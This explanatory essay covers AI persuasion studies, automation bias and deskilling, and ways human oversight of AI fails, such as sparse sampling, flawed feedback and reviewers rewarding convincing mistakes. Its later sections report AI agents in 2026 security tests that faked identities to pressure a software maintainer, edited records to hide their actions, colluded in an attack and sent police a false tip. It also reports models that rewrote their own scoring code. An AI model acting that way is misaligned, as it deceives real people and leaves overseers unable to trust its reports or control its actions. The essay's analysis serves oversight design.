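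That is evidence against one part of Hinton's view. He expects AI to learn what works on people from more experience than any human could have, but in this experiment its advantage seems to have come from making more claims. The AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across all the groups, both human and AI, the number of such claims predicted most of the difference in how far opinions moved.

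Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally linked to persuasion. People whose conversation partner had made a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to feel that the partner had lied or made things up. Participants knew that someone was trying to persuade them, but they couldn't tell which claims to disbelieve.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, similarly found that AI models could raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it when 3,996 Americans discussed one they were unsure about. People a model had misled rated it as more informative than people it had corrected did, and they came away trusting AI more. However, correcting the false claims afterwards undid the effect, and telling the model to give only accurate information made it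 much less effective at promoting the theory. Such an instruction is an effective safeguard against lies, but it would not stop an AI adviser from steering people by choosing which true statements to present.

The changes in opinion in Hackenburg and colleagues' study also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Straight after the conversation, people who had talked to an AI gave Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than the control group, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more. Neither effect showed up in a new donation decision about four and a half months later. Fading matters much more for an election in the autumn than for the official, because the licence she signs on the day remains valid after she has forgotten the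 argument for it.

### Whether persuasive power grows with capability

Tadepalli recalls that in October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. AI has since become superhuman at persuasion in text conversations between strangers. A review of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 found AI about as persuasive as people on average, and by 2026 it was beating champions. Hinton's argument depends on whether this trend will continue as systems become more capable in general.

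The most direct test is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 British adults discussed political questions with models of very different sizes. Each tenfold increase in size, measured by the computation used in a model's initial training, added about 1.6 percentage points to the change in opinion. For comparison, one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by 8.6 points. If the trend held, a model with a thousand times the computation would gain a little under 5 points, which is a considerable improvement but would still leave it far from irresistible.

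Among the models that companies had finished for public use, the estimated gain from greater size was 0.3 points and could easily have been zero. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently of equal size, differed by 3.5 points, probably because OpenAI had trained them differently in the later stages. The researchers also had a small model generate at least 12 possible replies each time, then sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of a far larger model. Giving the models personal information about the user added less than half a point.

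These results make it seem less likely that AI models will suddenly become superhuman at persuasion just by getting larger. But if persuasiveness depends mainly on deliberate training, a company or government that wants a persuasive system doesn't have to wait for a more intelligent one. The methods that made models more persuasive in 2025 also made them less accurate.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, give more weight to general capability, concluding that recent gains in it have made models substantially more persuasive. They tested seven models on 19,145 people. A conversation with a model from mid-2025 raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay cheaper, in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. An earlier experiment with an older model had found no significant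 difference between the two.

Their own comparison between companies makes this less certain. Anthropic's Claude models were generally the most persuasive and xAI's Grok 4 generally the least, although xAI had reported that Grok 4 scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a difficult expert exam. The results also raise doubts about the importance of volume. Telling the models to rely on facts and evidence made no difference overall, but made OpenAI's models considerably less persuasive. The models shifted opinion more when they urged people to do something, such as sign a petition, than when they cited many sources, though this is only a correlation.

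Persuasive power has grown alongside capability, but nobody has shown that one causes the other. The tests also changed over the same period, from single messages to live conversations, which are more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a message written by the same model.

### Orders, stakes and the missing superior mind

In all four main experiments from 2026, researchers told the AI to persuade people. The experiments therefore measure AI's ability to persuade, and provide almost no evidence about whether a system would steer people for reasons of its own. The British safety test in which an agent arranged support from a fake user is more relevant to that question. The limitation hardly matters for the company that wants to win contracts from 20 ministries, because the company can tell the AI to persuade people.

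The stakes were also tiny. People chose an e-book that cost at most $10, gave away part of a pound, or decided what to do with a bonus of a few dollars. Someone signing away a hospital or releasing a dangerous system would presumably think harder. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't ethically cause real harm, so experiments of this kind may never show whether AI can steer people when the stakes are high. A ministry could get closer to an answer by testing officials on old files whose outcomes it already knows. It could give half the officials a slanted AI adviser and the other half an honest one, then compare their decisions without putting any applicant at risk.

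Finally, none of these studies involves a system as far above its audience as an adult is above a small child. The AI in the debating study wrote faster than anyone could, but an ordinary adult could follow its arguments. Its lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points with people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points with people who knew relatively more. That difference is a slight hint in the direction Hinton would expect, but the gap between a better-informed and a worse-informed adult is so much smaller than the one he has in mind that the comparison is almost no guide to how far the effect would go. The chatbot in the bookshop didn't need such a gap to steer shoppers, who could judge a book as well as anyone, because it wrote the descriptions they judged from.

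## Whether people keep judging for themselves when the machine is usually right

An adviser with no hidden aim could still end up making the decisions if the people it advises stopped judging its answers. They may have good reason to stop, as the licensing official did when her system was more accurate than she was and she couldn't tell when it was wrong. So a more useful test of whether people still use their own judgment is whether they overrule a system more often when it is wrong than when it is right. How often they overrule it overall is a poor measure, because someone who overruled it at random would only add mistakes.

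### Following wrong advice

Some of the earliest experiments on automation bias used simulated cockpits. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to watch a set of gauges, and gave some of them a computer aid that was usually but not always right. When the aid failed to mention something the gauges showed, students who had the aid missed it about 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students without one. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time. Researchers call the first kind of mistake an error of omission and the second an error of commission (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026). An official who reads only summaries is especially exposed to errors of omission, because nothing in front of her suggests that anything is missing.

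Unlike the cockpit aid, language models give a fluent explanation of each answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and access to a chatbot that sometimes answered wrongly. Gizmodo gives an example of this type of puzzle: if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long would 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but many people first think of 100. Orland (2026) reports in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* that participants accepted the chatbot's faulty reasoning 73.2 per cent of the time and overruled it 19.7 per cent.

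These puzzles make a wrong answer tempting, so some participants would have got them wrong without the chatbot. But Shaw and Nave found that faulty answers from the chatbot lowered people's accuracy whether or not they were under time pressure, and that incentives for accuracy did not remove the effect. People deferred more if they trusted AI more, scored lower on fluid intelligence, or enjoyed effortful thinking less. Unlike the licensing official, everyone in this experiment could have used simple arithmetic to check the chatbot's answer against the question itself.

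An official who is unsure can also pass a file to a colleague, but only if she admits that she doesn't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people were less willing to admit this after receiving AI advice, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate.

Experts do better than the puzzle-solvers, though not always by much. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious disease medicine, mentions a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. The researchers showed them made-up suggested ratings, which the radiologists believed came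 from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Gave the right rating when the suggestion was wrong | Gave a wrong rating when the suggestion was right |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% |

The inexperienced radiologists corrected the machine's mistakes about as often as they changed its right answers to wrong ones, so their judgment added almost nothing. The very experienced ones could partly tell good suggestions from bad, but still missed more than half of the bad ones.

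The same figures show when a human reviewer improves on a machine. Suppose she corrects a share c of its wrong answers and spoils a share s of its right ones. If the machine is right with probability a, her review helps only when

(1 − a)·c > a·s,

which means that a must be less than c/(c + s). For the very experienced radiologists this limit is 72 per cent. The suggestions in the experiment were right 70 per cent of the time, so the radiologists' final ratings were very slightly better, at about 71 per cent. If they reviewed a machine that was right 95 per cent of the time and behaved in the same way, they would bring its accuracy down to about 80 per cent. They would probably trust a better machine more, so the real loss would be smaller. But a hospital manager who only counted errors would want to stop them from reviewing, even though they caught nearly half of the machine's mistakes.

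### Rejecting good advice

People also ignore machines that are better than they are. In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, for example about how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

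*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) examined how often cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and members of the general public followed incorrect advice or rejected correct advice. It found that 9.0 per cent of the public and 3.9 per cent of the cadets followed incorrect advice, and that rejecting correct advice was significantly more common in both groups. These percentages appear to include people who received correct advice, so the rate among those who received incorrect advice must have been higher. The cadets' training or experience seems to have made them better at rejecting incorrect advice, but they were still reluctant to accept correct advice.

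Doctors can have the same difficulty. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored a median of 76 per cent, and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Access made little difference even though the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it. Later trials found somewhat larger benefits, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), particularly when doctors had training in using AI or when the model was part of how they worked together.

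These results are good evidence against the idea that people automatically obey machines. They are less reassuring about the future, because the aversion in Dietvorst's experiments depended on people seeing the machine make mistakes. A better system makes fewer mistakes, and those that remain are often harder to see. The doctors in the 2024 trial also had to choose to consult the model, whereas the official finds a recommendation on every file.

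### Whether people lose the skill to check

A reviewer has to recognise a bad recommendation before they can overrule it. The most commonly cited study on loss of skill is about colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it for some examinations but not others, depending on the date. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

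Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, when working without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4 per cent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio and colleagues calls this a fall of 6 per cent, but it was 6 percentage points, about a fifth of the original rate. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was over 27 years.

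This was an observational study, so the AI may not have caused the fall. Budzyń and colleagues still found the fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex. But with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, no better than they had done without any help a few months earlier, and this is hard to explain by loss of skill alone. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had become worse and the AI made up only part of the loss. The mix of patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. If these patients had fewer adenomas, or if the doctors were busier, detection rates would have fallen both with and without the AI.

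A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss in doctors' ability to detect polyps after using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of colonoscopies, then 26.7 and then 27.2, which is practically unchanged. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI and were at 36.3 per cent without it again, not significantly different from where they started. The trial can't rule out a moderate loss, though, because the margin of error for experienced doctors still allows a fall to about 23 per cent.

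*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from 2025, describes a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, which followed doctors at one centre for three years. Their detection rate without AI did not decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better. The system's developers were among the authors. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues found that trainees who had learned with AI did better in their later examinations, but the study included only six doctors.

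Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish and Norwegian results could differ because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI altogether when the researchers retested them, while the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. AI may therefore make people less attentive while they work with it, without permanently damaging their skill. That would be good news for a ministry that wanted to switch its system off, but it would help the official much less, because she has to check the system's work while she is using it.

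### What people hand over in ordinary conversations

Experiments and hospital records cover narrow tasks that researchers can score, but most people who use a chatbot bring it their own problems, and nobody scores the answers. *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026 by Anthropic researchers and co-authors including David Duvenaud, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model first screened out conversations with hardly any bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales.

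Three scales rate conversations with Claude by their potential for harm rather than actual harm, because one can rarely tell from a transcript what a user really values or does afterwards. The first scale covers distorted beliefs. A conversation counts as severe if, for example, Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot. The second covers moral judgments that users leave to Claude, and a severe case might be a user who trusts only Claude for ethical guidance. The third covers personal decisions and actions. In some of those conversations, users asked Claude to write complete romantic messages and tell them when to send them, then came back for the next instruction.

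Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, made up 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases on the other two scales each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, and found that users had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some of those who acted against their values had sent a message that Claude wrote and regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't necessarily go back and tell it. For a service with 100 million conversations a day, even a rate of 0.076 per cent would mean 76,000 severe cases a day.

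About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for harm, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. The researchers also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose over the year but stayed below 10 per cent. The researchers couldn't tell whether the rise came from a change in Claude, its users or the kind of people who leave ratings.

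Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, and to those in which they had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings fell well below average only when there were signs, often including regret, that users had acted or judged against their own values. Companies that train models on such ratings may therefore be rewarding harmful behaviour. The researchers tested this with one of the models that Anthropic uses to predict which answers people will prefer. On prompts designed to bring out the problem, choosing the answers it scored highest neither increased nor reduced the harmful ones much.

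This study is the best available evidence about everyday use, but it doesn't measure how often people defer. The researchers don't consider deference harmful in itself, and they count the loss of a skill as harm only if the skill matters for seeing the world accurately or acting on one's values. By that standard, a driver who can no longer navigate by the stars has lost nothing important. A programmer who accepts 500 lines of code without reading them would probably not appear in the results. The study also covers consumers, so it provides little evidence about officials whose employers gave them the system.

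The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes autonomy as the ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. It reports early signs that AI can weaken people's critical thinking, including a study of 666 people in which heavier users rated their own critical thinking lower. The study found only a correlation, which could arise because people who dislike thinking hard use AI more. The report also cites an experiment in which a chatbot that helped people write shifted the opinions in the text and then the writers' own opinions. It notes that hardly any research follows users for long, and calls the possibility of such effects adding up to damage across society "highly speculative".

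### Approval without scrutiny

Institutions can lose human judgment faster than individuals do, because they decide how much time each reviewer has. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program had picked out claims in which the treatment didn't match the diagnosis, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the process sped up payment for routine tests and did not deny anyone care, because the patients had already had the tests. If ProPublica's figures are right, the doctors had no time to read the medical files and weigh the program's advice, so "automation bias" is a poor description of what happened. Training them to be more sceptical would have made no difference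 unless Cigna had also given them more time.

The most serious allegation of this kind concerns the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner Local Call that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man. According to Abraham, the officers knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said its information systems were only tools for analysts, who had to verify each target independently.

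Outsiders can't tell from these accounts what happened. But if the officer described the procedure correctly, it could not have caught most of the errors that mattered, because checking that a target is male doesn't show whether the system has mistaken him for a militant. On a list of 37,000 people, a 10 per cent error rate would mean 3,700 were wrongly marked. At 20 seconds each, one officer could go through the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

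In September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over military decisions that involve AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Civilian experts have described a similar problem that develops more slowly. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) drew on the research literature and interviews with 14 specialists in fields such as AI security and digital investigations. They concluded that as agents prove useful, the people in charge review the agents' work less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually give them authority that nobody meant to transfer. This conclusion is expert judgment rather than measurement, but it fits the laboratory results.

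### Designs that keep people attentive

Making people answer before they see the machine's recommendation is one of the better-supported remedies, and *Trusting the Tool* lists it among the measures that reduce over-reliance. In an experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts likewise estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour before the AI could influence them. In 560 assessments with AI support, they switched to the AI's side of an important threshold only 67 times. In 29 cases they corrected a mistake, and in 38, or about 7 per cent of all assessments, they gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Time pressure made such errors larger but not more frequent.

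Deciding before seeing the machine's answer takes nearly as long as doing the work without a machine, so a busy office could only ask for it on a sample of files. People may also dislike it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that users gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A company that chose its designs by customer satisfaction would therefore tend to drop the most effective ones.

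Another approach is to ask the system to explain itself, but the results are mixed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that explanations sometimes increase people's trust in wrong recommendations. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations help when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. If the system recommends refusing a licence because the fire certificate expired in March, the official can look at the certificate. If it instead cites the applicant's overall risk profile, she can only decide whether that sounds plausible.

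The Safety Report describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. Some systems let users agree with one click but require a written justification for every objection. Reversing that arrangement, at least for important files, would be easy.

Regular practice without the machine may not be enough to keep people alert. The Polish doctors still did nearly half of their examinations with the AI switched off, and their detection rate fell anyway, though the AI may not have caused the drop.

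The Safety Report also mentions "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff rely too much on AI. An office could do this by planting wrong recommendations among the real ones. Suppose the official handles 20 files a day and the system is wrong on one in 100. She meets a real error about once a week, and may not learn of it for years. If her office planted one error a day, she would know by the evening whether she had caught it. After 100 working days, the office would know her success rate to within about ten percentage points. It would have to remove the planted errors before they affected anyone, and it could only plant mistakes that someone there already knew how to recognise.

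## How human oversight can fail while appearing to work

The office could use planted errors to check whether the official is paying attention, but not whether she gets the information she needs. Even an alert reviewer will miss a bad decision if she receives no information about it. Automation bias is therefore only one way human oversight can fail. Other failures come from how an office arranges its checks, and would remain even if every reviewer were tireless and sceptical.

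### Control depends on feedback

Safety engineers have long looked for such weaknesses by treating any supervised system as a loop. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to AI. In the loop, a controller decides what should happen, an actuator carries out the decision, a process does the work, and a sensor measures the result and sends it back to the controller. In a heated room, the thermostat is the controller, the valve is the actuator and the thermometer is the sensor. If someone mounts the thermometer next to the radiator, the heating will switch off while the room is still cold, even though every part works as designed.

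In the licensing office, the official is the controller, and her sensor is mostly the system's own summaries.

Barrett and colleagues write that feedback can go wrong by being missing, late, incorrect or manipulated. Only manipulation requires a system that works against its overseer. If the system leaves out an applicant's earlier bankruptcy because the developers asked for short summaries, the official is no better off than if it had hidden the bankruptcy on purpose.

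A controller also needs an accurate idea of what the process is trying to do. Barrett and colleagues describe a case in which designers want a system to pursue goal X, but its training rewards a slightly different goal, X′, and no test distinguishes the two. In the licensing office, X might be approving sound businesses and X′ approving businesses whose papers are in order. For years, both goals could lead to approving nearly the same applicants. Then some fraudsters learn to file perfect papers, and the system approves them all. The official's earlier checks were accurate but never included a case where the two goals required different decisions.

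The best protection is a source of information that the system doesn't produce. Barrett and colleagues describe an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag bomb plots. Its overseers read samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations, and compare the agent's flags with what the agency learns elsewhere. If the agent flags 100 conversations and 90 turn out to be real plots, the overseers know that ten were false alarms, but they can't tell from those 100 conversations whether the agent missed five plots or 500. The licensing office could get similar information by visiting some of the businesses. This takes far more work than reading summaries, so a busy office will be tempted to skip it.

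Barrett and colleagues note that analysts have used the method on companies, where a chief executive directs thousands of people who together know far more than she does. This comparison is more hopeful than Hinton's, in which a five-year-old supervises a tough adult. But they examine only a simple loop with people in control, and they leave open whether the method would apply to AI far above human level.

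### What a sample can find

An office that can't read every decision usually reads a sample. Suppose the system makes 10,000 decisions a year and a reviewer reads a random 2 per cent of them, or 200. Suppose also that the system steered five of the 10,000 by slanting its summaries towards a particular result. Each of the five has a 98 per cent chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all five are left out is about 0.98⁵, or 90.4 per cent. The chance that the reviewer reads at least one is therefore about 9.6 per cent.

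Reading a steered decision helps only if she recognises it as steered. If she recognises half of those she reads, each of the five has a 99 per cent chance of going unnoticed, and her chance of finding at least one falls to 4.9 per cent. Reading more decisions raises that chance, but slowly.

| Share of decisions she reads | Chance of finding at least one, if she recognises all she reads | If she recognises half |
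|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.6% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 41% | 23% |
| 25% | 76% | 49% |
| 50% | 97% | 76% |

A random sample of 200 from 10,000 decisions works well for measuring ordinary errors. If the reviewer finds ten errors, she can report that the true rate is probably between 2 and 8 per cent. But her manager could be misled if he takes the same report as evidence that the system has not been steering the office's decisions. If the system had steered about 150 of the 10,000, there would be about a one in 20 chance that the sample included none of them. If the reviewer recognised only half of the steered decisions she read, the system could have steered about 300 with the same chance of going unnoticed.

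She can do much better if she knows which decisions to read. Suppose only 500 of the decisions involve large sums, and all five steered ones are among them. If she spends her 200 readings on those 500, her chance of reading at least one steered decision rises to about 92 per cent. This is a strong argument for concentrating review on the decisions that could do the most damage, but it depends on people knowing which decisions those are. The decision about whether to replace two retiring inspectors looked like routine staffing.

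Organisations also tend to weaken checks that find nothing. Barrett and colleagues warn that organisations relax their rules after a period without accidents, even when they have only been lucky. If a system steers five decisions a year, and a reviewer reads 2 per cent of the files and recognises half of the steered ones among them, the reviewer has about a 60 per cent chance of finding none in ten years. After ten clean reports, someone will probably propose reducing the share of files read to 1 per cent.

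### When reviewers reward a convincing mistake

Reviewers also influence which systems an office uses, because developers and customers prefer versions whose answers people approve. Suppose the office is choosing between version A, which is right on 90 files in 100, and version B, which is right on 85. Reviewers approve 95 per cent of the right answers from either version. They catch 60 per cent of A's mistakes but only 20 per cent of B's, because B's explanations are more convincing.

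Reviewers then approve 89.5 per cent of A's answers and about 92.8 per cent of B's, so the office chooses B. The mistakes that reviewers miss triple, from 4 files in 100 to 12, even though the approval rate rises. This can happen even if B has no goals. The office could avoid the error by comparing the versions on old files whose outcomes it knows, as long as it has enough of them and the applicants haven't changed much since.

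A system may also learn to tamper with its own scoring. Uuk and colleagues discuss an experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. In fewer than 1 per cent of trials, the models then rewrote the code that scored them, without being trained to do so. Further training at best made this rarer. The experiment shows that tampering can develop from ordinary cheating, but because the sequence of tasks was artificial, it is a poor guide to how often this would happen.

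### More records than anyone can read

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched its records for cases in which its Claude models had gained access to outsiders' computers during security tests. AI agents carried out the first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did in each run), but they missed a set that should have been included. Staff came across that set in August and found another incident in it, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

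The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million of these, and Claude reviewed them. At one minute each, one person would have needed about 85 working years to read the 9.2 million, and more than 4,000 to read the full set. Without a machine to review them, the transcripts would have gone unread.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had the same problem when it examined OpenAI's records of the break-in at Hugging Face, which included more than a thousand very long transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) acknowledges that the team had to leave much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents".

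Using AI to check AI helps less when both have the same weaknesses. Suppose one AI reviewer catches 80 per cent of problems. If a second, equally accurate reviewer makes mistakes independently of the first, it catches 80 per cent of what is left, and the pair misses 4 per cent. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first, it will make nearly the same mistakes, and the pair may miss almost 20 per cent, even though the records show two checks in both cases.

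Anthropic's larger search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. This is useful evidence, much as catching a planted error is. But similar searches had already found those four, so the result is stronger evidence about incidents of the same kind than about any that Claude would have trouble recognising.

Oversight is harder when an AI acts quickly, because reviewing records can't prevent actions that have already happened. An agent that acts once a second takes 3,600 actions between hourly reports. Barrett and colleagues point out that an overseer who is too slow to react has to predict what the system will do, and people predict complex AI systems poorly. Automatic cut-offs can act in time, but only against behaviour that someone anticipated.

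### The British test of July 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was able to see how well such arrangements hold up during a cybersecurity exercise in which an agent had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

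In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed harmful code to a real, publicly used software project. The project's maintainers decide what goes into the software. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone, but it invented several people and used them to pressure one of the maintainers to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

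This is the closest real case so far to an AI steering its overseer, since the maintainer's approval was the safeguard and the agent tried to get it by faking other people's opinions. The maintainer refused, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. Meanwhile, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

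The maintainer had two advantages over the licensing official. A maintainer can read the code itself instead of its author's summary, and refusing a stranger's proposal is a normal part of the job. The official would have had to disagree with a system whose advice had been good for years.

AISI's own oversight worked less well than its quick response suggests. The unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. AISI had no live monitoring designed for the exercise, and the alert came from a general system for detecting suspicious traffic. AISI concluded that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people being vigilant. It is now introducing live monitoring that can block such actions, and is tightening controls on internet access.

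The test conditions also contributed to the agents' behaviour. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. Neither model was on sale in that form. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its limits, and nobody had told the agents not to use the internet to deceive people. These conditions don't explain everything, because some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. AISI stresses that no agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems.

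The figure of 10 in 122 doesn't mean that agents behave this way 8 per cent of the time. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort. The runs also weren't independent, because that agent or another left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The rate differed greatly between models, and Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

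Outside experts drew different lessons in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," said Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who thinks that talk of rogue AI hides the human decisions behind the incident. Her explanation covers even the agent's worst behaviour, inventing identities, because human hackers do that too. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, was more worried that agents from several developers kept choosing unauthorised routes, although the companies have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to prevent it. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the summer's incidents had different causes, but that in all of them nobody was monitoring the agents.

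The two explanations are compatible. Mitchell's explanation implies that developers and testers should be more careful about what they ask for and what access they give. Hobbhahn worries that an agent will sometimes exceed even a carefully worded task, and AISI's runs with correct instructions support this concern. Martin's remedy would help in either case.

### What the incidents reveal about active loss of control

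The OpenAI case involved many more agents. METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record, always on a small scale.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further cases in which Claude had acted on real websites in ways nobody intended, with minimal real-world impact. In one case, on 18 July, Claude sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October (Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)).

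That same month, Uuk and colleagues published their assessment of the evidence for active loss of control. It covers none of these incidents because they stopped searching for studies in August 2025. They scored each study on whether it measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold in real use. No study scored well on the last of these. Strategic deception, or creating false beliefs to achieve a goal, had the broadest support. Of seven assessments, four weakly supported it, one weakly contradicted it, and two rested on studies with serious flaws. It was also the only property they would still have called "weakly plausible" under stricter scoring.

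Most of those deception studies pushed the model towards deceiving people, and they took place in invented settings. The British incident avoids some of these limitations, because an agent tried to deceive a real person without being instructed to. But nobody varied the conditions one at a time, as in an experiment, so nobody can say which of them mattered or how common the behaviour would be elsewhere. Uuk and colleagues think researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically without taking irresponsible risks. If they are right, accidents will remain some of the most realistic evidence available.

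It is harder to settle whether the agents knew what they were doing. Uuk and colleagues judged situational awareness, a model's ability to know and use facts about its own circumstances, "weakly implausible" in the systems they covered, but more generous scoring would have reversed that judgment. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated over the summer, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic later edited one transcript to make it clearer that this was false. Mythos 5 still attacked, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. So a mistaken belief that it was in a simulation can't fully explain the attack, at least in that case.

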